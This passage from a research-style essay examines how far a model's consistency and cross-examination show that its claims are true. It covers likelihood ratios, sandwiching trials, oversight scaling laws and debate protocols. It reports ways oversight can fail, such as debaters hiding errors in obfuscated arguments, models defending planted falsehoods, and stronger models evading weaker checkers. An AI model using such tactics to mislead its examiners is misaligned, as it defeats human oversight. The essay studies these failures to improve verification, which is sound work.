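Every agent was more likely to be right when it was consistent, but consistency was worst at detecting failures in the most accurate agent. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and the percentages in the last column come from small numbers. Claude was consistent on 20 of the 33 questions it got wrong, and Llama on 11 of 44. The AUROC figures also somewhat overstate how well consistency detects failures, because Mehta reports whichever measure of consistency worked best for each agent.

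Some of the link between consistency and correctness exists because agents tend to answer easy questions both consistently and correctly. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from how often the four agents got it right. After allowing for difficulty, more varied behaviour still went with lower accuracy for three agents, but for Claude the correlation was 0.01. On questions of similar difficulty, Claude's consistency therefore gave no detectable sign of which answers were right. Mehta attributes this to Claude being both consistent and right on so many questions that little variation remained to measure.

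On the 36 hardest questions, consistent answers were 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four agents when Mehta scored answers by how many words they shared with the answer key. The automatic scoring used at first had made consistent answers seem less accurate for three of the four. Agents were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and that scoring marked 52 of them wrong. But about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul".

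The other 70% or so were real errors that the agents made consistently. The 61% and 25% figures use the original scoring, so both probably include some right answers marked wrong. An agent may word a right answer in an unexpected way in every run, and a strict scorer will then wrongly record a self-consistent error.

Mehta also compared two ways of using agreement. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it to 87–88% for three of the agents, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained about one point. Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for correcting them, though about one in eight of the trusted answers was still wrong.

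### Reasoning and misleading context

None of the models in Tan and colleagues' study reasoned at length before answering, as leading models now do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested what reasoning changes by using two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, would match:

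C = (the sum over all wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1)) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them were a. If a model is wrong six times, answering 12 four times and 15 twice, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on, for both sizes of model and on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the larger model's average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Several of the ten differences were uncertain on their own, so the main evidence is that all ten went in the same direction. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. It thus had much the same effect as size did in Tan and colleagues' study, in that there were fewer errors but they matched more often.

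An irrelevant passage in a question can also cause errors that look sound. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the correct answer. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the share of responses whose final answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. Answers were also about as stable across five runs as they were without the passage. An examiner who compared each answer with its explanation would have seen almost no sign that accuracy had fallen.

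Akimitsu also reports that models with no reasoning mode repeated one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered. The evidence is thin. On a stability scale from 0 to 1, the misleading passage raised the score by about 0.02 for models with no reasoning mode and lowered it by about 0.02 for those that reasoned by default. Only five models had no reasoning mode, and the scale covers right answers as well as wrong ones. The result doesn't conflict with Althoubi's, which is about how often wrong answers match rather than how a misleading passage changes stability.

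An examiner has reason to vary the background given to the model as well as the wording of the questions, because if every session contains the same misleading paragraph, the model may make the same mistake in all of them. Removing details that seem unnecessary may change the answer, but an examiner who knows less than the model may not be able to tell which details matter.

### Whether different questions would find these errors

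Answers that agree are still more likely to be right. In Althoubi's experiments on Qwen3, agreement among eight answers predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96. The link can be much weaker on hard questions. In Ding's audit, as described by Althoubi, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of a set of difficult science questions even when over 80% of its samples agreed. The precise figure is uncertain because the graduate class that did the runs did not record the exact model versions. Some of the agreement also came from models favouring options in certain positions, whatever those options contained.

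Most of these experiments involved repeating one question, with small changes at most. SAC3, a method designed to catch errors that repetition misses, rewords the question and compares the answers. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) notes that SAC3's developers got similar results with two to five rewordings. But a reworded question still asks for the same fact. In cross-examination, the examiner asks about other facts that should fit the claim, which could expose an error that the model repeats every time it is asked the same question.

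Suppose a model has picked up the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It might say so in all 15 samples and still answer correctly that the federal parliament sits in Canberra. The false belief about cakes is different because the model's answers about ovens and bakeries changed to match it. Whether asking different questions helps expose a false belief therefore depends on how far it has spread into the model's other answers.

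Slocum and colleagues gave models both isolated and widespread falsehoods. Directly editing a model's stored facts often changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief, so questions about its consequences could have exposed it. Beliefs implanted with documents were more robust, and most survived four turns of debate in which another model pointed out the contradictions they caused. But a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking a different kind of question revealed a conflict that more physics problems might not have.

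These beliefs were probably more coherent than most natural errors. For each one, the researchers described in detail a world in which it was true, including supporting background and likely consequences, and generated the documents from that description. A mistake that a model absorbed from scattered web pages would seldom have such careful support.

Xu and colleagues used related questions about facts models had learned in ordinary training. They wrote about eight for each of 2,000 facts, covering such things as prerequisites and implications. Among facts that a model had answered correctly all 30 times, accuracy fell less under misleading answers from other agents when the model had also answered the related questions well. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it fell by 16.0 points in this group and by 25.7 points in the other. Repeating the original question had not revealed this difference. But the experiment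 covered only right answers, and the researchers scored the related questions against a key, which an examiner facing a stronger model would not have.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, also asked models linked but different questions. Each model produced something to a specification, such as an example of a concept or an explanation with a deliberate gap, and then judged whether the result met it. Across ten models, the ones that were more consistent on these pairs also reproduced more medical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical benchmark.

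Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made on it. The result across models weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, and a model could look consistent just because it tended to answer yes.

To test this directly, a researcher would collect errors that a model repeats in every sample, ask the model about their consequences in separate sessions, and count how many produce a contradiction. The researcher would do the same with right answers to measure false alarms. None of these studies did this. Potash used decompositions to track errors within single models, but the errors were in probability estimates. Cohen and colleagues asked different questions about ordinary factual errors and found that the model gave false supporting answers for many of the claims that passed, but they did not separate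 out the errors that the model would have repeated every time.

Until someone runs that experiment, an examiner should favour consequences, such as where Australia's parliament sits, that the model probably learned from different sources than the claim. The rule linking the claim to the consequence must also hold. Parliaments do not always sit in capitals, as the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam.

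## Calculating what a pass is worth

Suppose an examiner has asked where Australia's parliament sits, along with every other question it could think of, and has found no contradiction. It should usually believe the claim more than before, by an amount that depends on how often a false claim would have passed the same questions. If 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones pass an examination, a pass is no evidence that a claim is true.

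The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the examination rejects, and the miss rate is the share of false claims that pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate, which is how many times as likely a true claim is to pass as a false one.

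The numbers here come from Cohen and colleagues' results on PopQA, the collection of questions about obscure subjects. When ChatGPT examined its own claims, 45.6% of them were true, so the odds that a claim was true before the examination were 0.456/0.544, or 0.84. The examiner passed 85% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.16, or about 5.3. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 4.5 after a pass, or a probability of 82%. Equivalently, of every 1,000 claims, about 388 true ones and 87 false ones passed, so 82% of the 475 that passed were true.

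On LAMA, the collection built from simple facts, 80.9% of ChatGPT's claims were true. The same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 4.0 and a 94% probability that a claim that passed was true. A LAMA claim that passed was more likely to be true than a PopQA claim that passed, although the pass was weaker evidence.

### What the pass adds to the model's record

Agreement between repeated runs can be treated as a simple examination. Mehta's four agents answered questions that required several searches. The answer from one run is the claim, and it passes if two more runs give the same answer. An agent's accuracy on a single run gives the odds before the test, and its accuracy when all three runs agree gives the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. Mehta also reports how often the three runs agreed, which is enough to calculate the miss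 and false-alarm rates.

| Agent in Mehta | Right before the test (%) | Right after a pass (%) | Likelihood ratio | Miss rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 | 26 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 88.1 | 1.9 | 32 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 1.6 | 41 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 73.4 | 1.1 | 62 | 34 |

For the first three agents, the ratio falls as accuracy rises. That is what one would expect if better models make fewer mistakes but repeat a larger share of them. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, because it was the least accurate of the four, yet its agreement was worth almost nothing.

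A different test was much more informative for Gemini. If a pass means that Mehta counted the agent as consistent over ten runs, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 for Gemini and between 1.4 and 1.7 for the other three. The ratio therefore depends on both the test and the model, and an examiner can't work it out from the model's general accuracy. The real ratios are probably somewhat higher, because Mehta's scoring marked some right answers wrong.

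Llama and Claude were almost equally likely to be right after a pass, but the pass added nearly 14 percentage points for Llama and only about six for Claude. Most of Claude's 87.8% came from its record. If a future model is right 98% of the time and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true only to 98.2%. Someone who heard only that the claim had passed and was 98% likely to be true might think the examination was the main reason for that probability.

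This matters when the record doesn't apply to the claim. Suppose Claude offers a proof of a kind it usually gets wrong, and the examiner gives it a 20% chance of being right. A pass with a ratio of 1.6 raises this to only 29%, and that ratio may not hold for proofs, since Mehta measured it on questions about encyclopedia articles. A good record on other subjects is also poor evidence if the model has a reason to deceive the examiner on this one.

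### Why more questions stop helping

Some false claims pass because the examiner misses a contradiction, and others because there is no contradiction to find. Let s be the share of false claims that the examinee would support consistently, whatever the examiner asked. Let m be the chance that the examination misses a contradiction when one exists. Then

miss rate = s + (1 − s)m

More questions can lower m but not s, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/s, even if the examiner finds every contradiction and never rejects a true claim. If 10% of false claims have no contradiction to find, a pass can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 10.

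False alarms make matters worse, because the chance of one grows with every question. Suppose that s is 10%, and that each question has a 50% chance of exposing a contradiction if there is one and a 3% chance of making a true claim look false. The results below assume that the examiner rejects the claim at the first apparent contradiction and that the questions succeed or fail independently.

| Questions | Miss rate (%) | Likelihood ratio with no false alarms | Likelihood ratio with false alarms |
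|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

Questions after the eighth do more harm than good, because they catch almost no more false claims but still lead the examiner to reject true ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse the same trade-off in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, for a person who questions a model and may make mistakes in checking its replies. They prove that a true claim's chance of passing is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. This guarantee weakens with every round. An examiner can reduce wrongful rejections by following up an apparent contradiction before rejecting the claim.

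Two examinations with the same miss rate can differ greatly in what a second pass would add. The 16% miss rate on PopQA could mean that s is 16% and the examiner caught every contradiction, so a second pass would catch nothing new. Or s could be zero, with the examiner missing contradictions at random. A second pass would then multiply the odds by 5.3 again and raise the probability from 82% to 96%. The true value of s is probably somewhere in between. The examiner missed a contradiction in the octahedron's numbers, but other false claims that passed may have had consistent support.

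Han (2026) gives a more general treatment in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, in which each false answer has its own chance of fooling a check. Early checks catch the easy errors, so the remaining errors are increasingly those that fool the checker, and each further pass is worth less than the last. Errors that always pass set a limit, which Han calls a "blind-spot ceiling".

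In one of Han's examples, an answer starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the average false answer has a 30% chance of passing each check. If the checks were independent, the answer would be 99.8% likely to be right after five passes. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same false answer, it would be 95.3% likely. Assuming independence makes the remaining chance of error look about 20 times smaller than it is. Han tested the theory only on artificial data, so the size of the correlation in real examinations is still unknown.

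Han recommends changing the kind of check, for example by using a different family of models or an outside source of evidence. A cross-examiner can do the same by asking a new kind of question. The implanted belief in a false law of gravity has a contradiction to find, so it counts towards m and not s, but an examiner who asks only for calculations would never find that contradiction.

### How both parts grow with the gap

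Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, and 20 of them are perfectly consistent. A newer model makes 50 errors, but 20 of them are still perfectly consistent. So s doubles from 20% to 40%, and the highest possible likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated questions to larger and larger models. After a perfect examination, 20 false claims remain in either case, so the newer model's surviving claims are no less reliable. The ratio falls because the examination has fewer errors to remove.

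The other part, m, grows when the examiner can't follow the answers well enough to see that they conflict. A more capable examinee's answers may also contain fewer obvious conflicts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the combined effect in a related setting. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge the written solutions without asking any questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, the likelihood ratio of its approval would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2.

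Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them got wrong at least once, so harder problems for the stronger model don't explain the drop. In the cases they read, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it. Obvious errors such as self-contradictions also became rarer as the models improved. The judges saw only the written solutions, though, whereas a cross-examiner could have asked about the early step.

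On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o helped little more as a judge than the small Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

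If an examiner had both a miss rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 49%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6, and a pass would make the claim less likely to be true. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure these two rates on the same set of solutions, so this is a possible risk rather than a finding. It could happen if a weak examiner accepts polished mistakes and rejects correct answers that it finds strange.

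### Planted falsehoods

To measure a miss rate, the examiner needs claims already known to be false. The easiest way to get them is to ask the examinee to make some up. Cohen and colleagues asked their models to answer questions wrongly on purpose, checked that the right answer did not appear, and examined the results. ChatGPT claimed, for example, that Fontenay, a place in France, is in Antarctica. The table compares the miss rates for these planted falsehoods with those for ChatGPT's real errors. Both use the vote of three examinations.

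| Collection | Planted falsehoods that passed (%) | Real errors that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.4 | 19.2 |
| Natural Questions | 5.8 | 23.9 |
| PopQA | 6.1 | 16.0 |

An examiner who used the planted falsehoods to estimate the miss rate on PopQA would get a likelihood ratio of 13.9 instead of 5.3, and a probability after a pass of 92% instead of 82%. On TriviaQA, the estimated miss rate would be about 14 times too low.

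This is probably because ChatGPT didn't believe the planted claims. It had made them up on request, and its answers to further questions probably drew on what it knew, not on false beliefs that fitted the claim. ChatGPT was also the examiner, so it could often recognise a planted falsehood from its own knowledge but was likely to share the examinee's real mistakes.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers further evidence that models treat their own errors differently. It reports that most of the models it covers fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they would correct if the same mistakes came from someone else. According to Han, an average of 64.5% of the errors survived self-checking across 14 open models. Han therefore insists that anyone measuring a miss rate should use the examinee's own errors, because a checker that is excellent at catching random mistakes can still be poor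 at catching these.

Planted falsehoods can still show how well the examination catches lies, provided that the examinee tries to defend them. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tests, in which they told one model to defend a wrong answer while another questioned it. The questioner rejected most of these defences. In ordinary runs on difficult science and general questions, however, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. For the other pairs, acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. An examination can therefore seem effective against deliberate falsehoods but be of little use against honest mistakes.

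A researcher could also train the examinee to believe a falsehood, as Slocum and colleagues did, and then examine it. That might make the test look worse than it is, because trained beliefs are probably more coherent than natural errors. If the examination catches 95% of invented falsehoods and 40% of trained ones, its catch rate for real errors may lie between the two, but only a trial on real errors can show whether it does.

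### How many errors the estimate needs

Such a trial needs many errors. If an examiner tests 60 false claims and none of them passes, the miss rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 1,200 questions to produce 60 errors. Better models make fewer errors on questions with known answers, and harder questions take a lot of work to mark. To measure false alarms, the examiner also needs true claims, which a good model produces in large numbers.

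Separating s from m is harder. An expert can read the transcripts of false claims that passed and look for contradictions that the examiner missed. That gives a lower limit for m's contribution, because other questions might have exposed more contradictions. Another method is examining the same false claims many times. Han shows that, given enough errors, two verdicts on each are enough to estimate how strongly the misses are correlated, but finding the ceiling takes far more verdicts on each error. Han simulated one case in which 10% of the errors always passed and another in which 10% passed 97% of the time. The results looked almost identical with five verdicts on each error, but Han could tell them apart with 50.

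A measured miss rate also goes out of date when the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* warns that a test on a fixed set of answers may understate how many false answers will pass once a model is trained against the checker, although nobody has measured this directly. The miss rate should therefore be estimated using errors from the version of the model that made the claim.

### Trials with weaker examiners

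Cohen and colleagues' figures come from examiners at least as strong as the examinee. To find out what a pass is worth when the examiner is weaker, a researcher can choose examiners who know less than the model and questions whose answers experts can mark. Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the examiners' and the experts'.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with an AI assistant that is now far out of date. People answered specialised exam questions from MMLU, or questions about a long story that they had five minutes to consult, and could question the assistant however they liked. The researchers left out one participant from each group of five because that person already outperformed the model. They used an answer key instead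 of experts.

On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone, the model scored 65.6% at its best, and participants with the model scored 75.4%. On the stories, those scores were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. People could therefore get more out of the model by questioning it than it gave on its own. Several of their methods were forms of cross-examination. On MMLU, they asked the model whether each possible answer was true or false, and reset the conversation before asking about the next one.

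The participants were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers into a confidence-weighted group vote. The vote was right on 78% of the MMLU questions overall, and on 81% of the 84 questions where it reached its maximum confidence of 99%. By the same calculation as before, maximum confidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. On the stories, accuracy rose from 86% overall to 88% at maximum confidence, which also gives about 1.2. With only 100 questions in each set, these ratios are imprecise, but the group was plainly overconfident. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they had little means of checking them.

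The experiment was also easier than a real examination because participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked. Someone measuring the value of a pass should withhold the answers until the end. They should also set the rules for passing and failing in advance, and use several examiners of different strengths to show how both error rates change with the gap between examiner and model.

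Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) pairs weak human supervisors with experts who evaluate the work afterwards but take no part in producing it. Evidence from everyday use is much scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

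### Projecting the results to a wider gap

These trials can cover only questions that experts can mark. For claims beyond the experts, the examiner has to project the results to a wider gap than anyone has tested. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, attempted this for four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading oversight. The game closest to cross-examination is debate, in which two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one.

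Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. It assigns ratings so that the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time if it is 100 points behind, 24% if it is 200 behind and 9% if it is 400 behind.

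Each model had a general rating, from a website where people compare models' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role and used them to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's. They allowed a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and chose the chain length that worked best. The calculated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, a game of hidden roles, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, 9.4% for a simulated escape and 51.7% for debate. The rates fell as the gap widened.

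A judge choosing at random in a debate would be right half the time, which helps explain why debate looks far better than the others. If the two answers are equally likely at the start, being right 51.7% of the time corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.07, so the verdict at that gap would provide almost no evidence about which answer is correct.

None of these percentages can be used as the miss rate of a cross-examination. In the code game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because working backdoors had become harder to spot. A success rate can therefore fall without detection getting worse. The general ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer, and they don't show differences between subjects.

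Projecting to larger gaps is also risky. Suppose an examiner wins 36% of the time at a gap of 100 points and 24% at 200. If skill in the game keeps rising in step with general ability, the Elo formula predicts 9% at 400. But if the stronger model had already reached its maximum skill at the game by 200, the examiner will still win 24% of the time. Both predictions fit the first two results equally well. Engels and colleagues' theory includes such limits, but they assumed that none applied when they calculated the success rates. They also multiplied the chances of success at each step of a chain, although a mistake at one step might cause another at the next.

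The miss rate could also be higher than the line predicts. For example, it could jump if a model became able to recognise the examiner's usual questions. An examiner can reasonably use a trend to estimate the miss rate for a gap slightly wider than those tested, but should give a range. For a much wider gap, the examiner should treat the miss rate as unknown.

### What to report

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI models in economic theory, points out that a checker that fails to refute a claim in the attempts it made has not certified the claim. Every report of a pass should respect that distinction. The guide adds that if the model proposing a claim and the model checking it share a flawed step, the flaw would go undetected.

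The report should therefore give the exact claim, the versions of the examiner and examinee, what is known about the gap between them on this subject, and the questions and answers in full. It should record whether the examinee could see its earlier answers, and list every apparent contradiction with the explanation the examiner accepted for it. It should also include the number of examinations the claim failed, because the published miss rate no longer applies if an examiner runs five and reports only the one the claim passed.

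The report should also say where its numbers come from. Suppose an engineer asks a model 12 questions about its claim about a bridge and finds no contradiction, so the claim passes. In an earlier trial with the same model, the same kind of questions and an equally weak examiner, experts had marked the claims as true or false. Of 80 false claims that the model had made in earnest, 40 passed, and of 200 true ones, 180 passed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If 70% of the model's claims of this kind are true, a pass raises the probability that this one is true to 81%. The 50% pass rate for false claims is based on only 80 claims, so the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%, which gives a probability between about 77% and 84%.

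The engineer should report the 70% and the 1.8 separately, so that a reader with a different view of the model's record can redo the calculation. If nobody has run such a trial, the engineer should report that the miss rate is unknown and not turn the pass into a probability.

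## Letting an equally capable model ask the questions

An engineer who can't think of a question that would expose a bad bridge design could have a second model, as capable as the one being examined, ask the questions. The second model looks for the weak point in the first one's argument, and a less capable judge, who may be the engineer, rules on that point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check.

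*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't work that way. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

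### Questioning a saved copy

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate at OpenAI with people as debaters and judges. One person defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and another defended a wrong one. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers required each debater to support an answer with smaller claims. The debate then moved to one of those claims, and so on until it reached a claim the judge could decide.

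Dishonest debaters could still use vague words and decide later what they meant. Suppose a debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the first of these, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible, and a judge who looks at only one won't notice that 5 is in both.

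The researchers' solution was a form of cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later and show its answers to the judge. The copy doesn't know which of its claims the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers the opponent's current argument.

In the example, the opponent asks the copy which numbers each range includes. If 5 belongs only to the first range, the second range contains one prime, 7, so the second claim is false. If 5 belongs only to the second range, the first contains just 2 and 3, so the first claim is false. If 5 belongs to both, the ranges overlap and the debater can't add the two counts. If the copy's answer differs from what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge both statements.

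Compared with questioning a model in separate sessions, debate adds a better questioner. An opponent who understands the argument can see that it depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints, and can ask the copy. People can't be copied, so the human debaters relied partly on good faith. If an answer seemed to depend on what had happened since the original statement, they went back to that statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there.

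In theory, this rule greatly extends what debate can settle. The theory treats the judge as a computer program with limited time and asks which problems two debaters could help it decide correctly. Without cross-examination, these are the problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Cross-examination expands this to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read, because their length can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

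Nobody has to write out such a proof. The opponent can ask one copy about one line and another copy about the next. The copies can't confer, so they can reliably agree only by describing the same fixed proof. If that proof contains an error, the opponent can lead the judge to it, and the judge reads only the few lines around it.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find an error in an argument of any length, which real debaters can't do. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, without this assumption, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with the computing power they have.

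### Flaws that neither side can find

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal the factors. No known method can efficiently find the factors of numbers like this.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. The debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none from X upwards (leaving aside the number itself). The opponent has run a quick primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but doesn't know where the factors are and so has to guess which one. The debater then splits the chosen range in two again. After 20 guesses, the debate is down to one of about a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. The judge checks that range and almost certainly finds that the dishonest debater is right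 about it.

The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater can answer it in the same way, by saying that the proof contains an error that is hard to find. Whichever argument the judge checks, the step they look at will almost always turn out to be true. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The researchers don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. The debater asserts a smaller claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then repeats the process. After ten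 such claims, about five will be false, which is usually enough to support a wrong answer, and not even the debater knows which ones are false.

Honest arguments can be just as long and just as fragile. In the ones Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect. An expert's confidence often comes from experience and from concepts that a layperson lacks, so it may take a very long argument to spell it out in steps that a layperson can check.

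Obfuscated arguments can therefore hide an error even from an examiner that is the examinee's equal.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the second model no longer has to find the flaw. The first model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to dispute one of these estimates as too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, which the prover splits in turn. After the last round, a person judges a small question directly.

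Suppose the prover's argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a part, most likely a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same tactic within that part, the next estimate will be off by only about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so it earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

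The estimator can't doubt everything, because its estimate for a claim has to match the one implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. Potash similarly compared models' direct estimates with their decompositions. The prover earns a reward for pointing out a mismatch in the right direction. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest prover that eventually catches a mismatch gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

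An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't overturn the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most

ρ × ε

of changing, however the errors are arranged. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and 60 out of 90 do. Removing the majority means overturning 15 of the 60, or one in four, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 90 steps, all of them necessary, one error is enough, so ρ is 90.

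The estimator can therefore defeat a correct but unstable proof by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They prove that even when an argument is unstable, the estimator has a strategy that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low.

The guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answers to all the smaller claims it makes, and it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 8 to the power of the number of parts, or about a billion for ten parts. The proof shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists, but constructing it by the proof's method would require the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The 2025 preprint defined stability wrongly in its main theorem,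 and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects this.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler procedure. The first model splits its claim into parts and says which of them are true. If the second model shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first model loses at once. Otherwise, the second model picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

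If the first model says that 60 of 90 studies favour the drug, but there is no majority, it must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. A random pick from those 60 has at least a one in four chance of finding a false report. If the argument has three levels, each as stable as this one, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Running 200 debates would catch it more than 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean answering 90³, or 729,000, small questions.

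This guarantee applies to each question. The second model needs to know only how the conclusion depends on each part, not which parts are false. A patient examiner who knew little about the subject could therefore take its place, as long as someone could judge the small questions at the end.

But Li and colleagues also prove that a procedure that can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs a number of verdicts that grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. For a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong, this is little better than checking every step. Better debating rules can't avoid this without a further assumption about how people judge.

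All these results also assume that the person answers the small final question correctly. Only experiments can show how often real judges answer it correctly.

### A judge who questions a single model

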